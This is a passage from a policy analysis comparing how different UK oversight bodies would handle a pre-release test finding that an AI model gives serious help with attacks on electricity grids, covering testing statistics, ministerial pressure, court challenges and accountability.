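|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental unit | Testers, the developer and ministers | The minister | The minister, or the unit with permission | Only the developer | The minister, if the public finds out |
| Voice-only statutory body | Testers and the developer, then ministers within hours | Its own leaders, by breaking the law | Its director | Only the developer | The director for the test, the minister for the response |
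| Statutory regulator | Testers and the developer, then ministers within hours | Its own leaders, or a court protecting secrets | Its board | The regulator, unless a court overrules it | The regulator's head, and ministers for the risk limit |
| Industry-funded body | Testers, the developer, the public supervisor and perhaps rival companies | Its board or its supervisor | Its board | The body, if membership is compulsory | The board, then the supervisor |

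#### Three weeks before release

Under any design, somebody should quickly warn the companies that run the grid so that they can look for the weakness. The departmental unit can probably do this fastest because it works beside the officials who already deal with those companies. A statutory body could be as fast if the law named the people it must warn.

Executives from rival developers may sit on the industry-funded body's board. They would profit if this launch slipped by a month, but they might also fear that the same test would find problems in their next model. Because of these conflicts of interest, they should leave the room when the board discusses the finding, but then very few of the remaining members might understand it.

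#### Two weeks before release

The developer and the testers may both be reporting honestly, since one side left the safeguards on. But no successes in 40 attempts is weak reassurance. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one workable plan. The testers would need to try breaking the safeguards, and they would also need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

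The departmental unit has to ask for this extra testing, and the developer can refuse because the launch is close. The voice-only body can insist on access, but if it runs out of time, the model is released anyway. The regulator can hold the model until the tests are finished. Under an industry-funded body, uncertainty about the model's risk delays the launch if the model must pass before release, but not if the body must prove it dangerous.

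#### One week before release

The minister is due to meet the developer about the data centre. If the monitoring unit is part of his department, he can ask its director to wait for "further work" before publishing. The request is hard to criticise because further work really is needed, and few people will know he made it.

The minister cannot give the voice-only body that instruction. He could hint that its budget is under review, but a missing summary would be obvious on the day the model came out. The director publishes a page explaining that the model gives serious help with attacks on electricity networks and that the developer disagrees. She or he leaves out the details an attacker would need. Under a comply-or-explain duty, the minister then has to answer publicly, in the same week he is courting the company.

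The regulator has less reason to publish early. Its lawyers are preparing an order and may advise it to stay quiet until the order has been served. The minister cannot cancel the order, but under the business committee's plan he could announce a looser limit for all models. He would have to explain why he was doing so a week before this launch. The industry-funded body's board can postpone its vote, and the minister can quietly encourage the delay through the public supervisor.

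#### Release day

British ministers have no general power to stop the launch, so under the first two designs the developer decides whether to go ahead. After a public warning, though, electricity companies might refuse to buy the model, and insurers might ask why the developer launched it. An American commerce secretary could try to stop the launch with export controls.

If a regulator orders a delay and the developer challenges it in court, a judge has a few days to decide whether the order stands until a full hearing. If the developer plans to let anybody download the model, suspending the order would settle the case, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. An industry-funded body can fail the model, but if membership is voluntary, the developer can leave and release it anyway.

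The right decision depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a month's delay costs the country £200 million and a successful attack would cost £10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 2 percentage points. But a minister and a regulator could both act in good faith and set different thresholds. A minister who also sees a 30% risk of losing an investment worth £1 billion would want a reduction of more than 5 points. A regulator whom people would blame for a blackout, but never for a lost data centre, might order the delay for a reduction of half a point.

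#### If the testers were wrong

A month later, engineers discover that the plans would have failed on a real grid. The voice-only body's director has to explain the poor test, and the minister has to explain any response to it. The developer has lost some sales, but its launch was not stopped. The regulator's mistake does more harm, and its head may face a parliamentary committee and a claim for damages. If the departmental unit kept its finding secret, its false alarm did little harm, but nobody outside government learns how reliable its tests are.

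Suppose the testers were right and an attack blacks out a city. Parliament can hold a minister who suppressed the unit's finding responsible only if somebody leaks it or an inquiry uncovers it. With the voice-only body, anybody can look up the warning and the minister's reply. If a regulator had approved the model, the minister could blame the regulator, unless he had loosened the limit himself. If an industry-funded board had approved it, voters could not remove the governors who voted or the companies that paid them, so they would have to hold the minister responsible for supervising the body badly.
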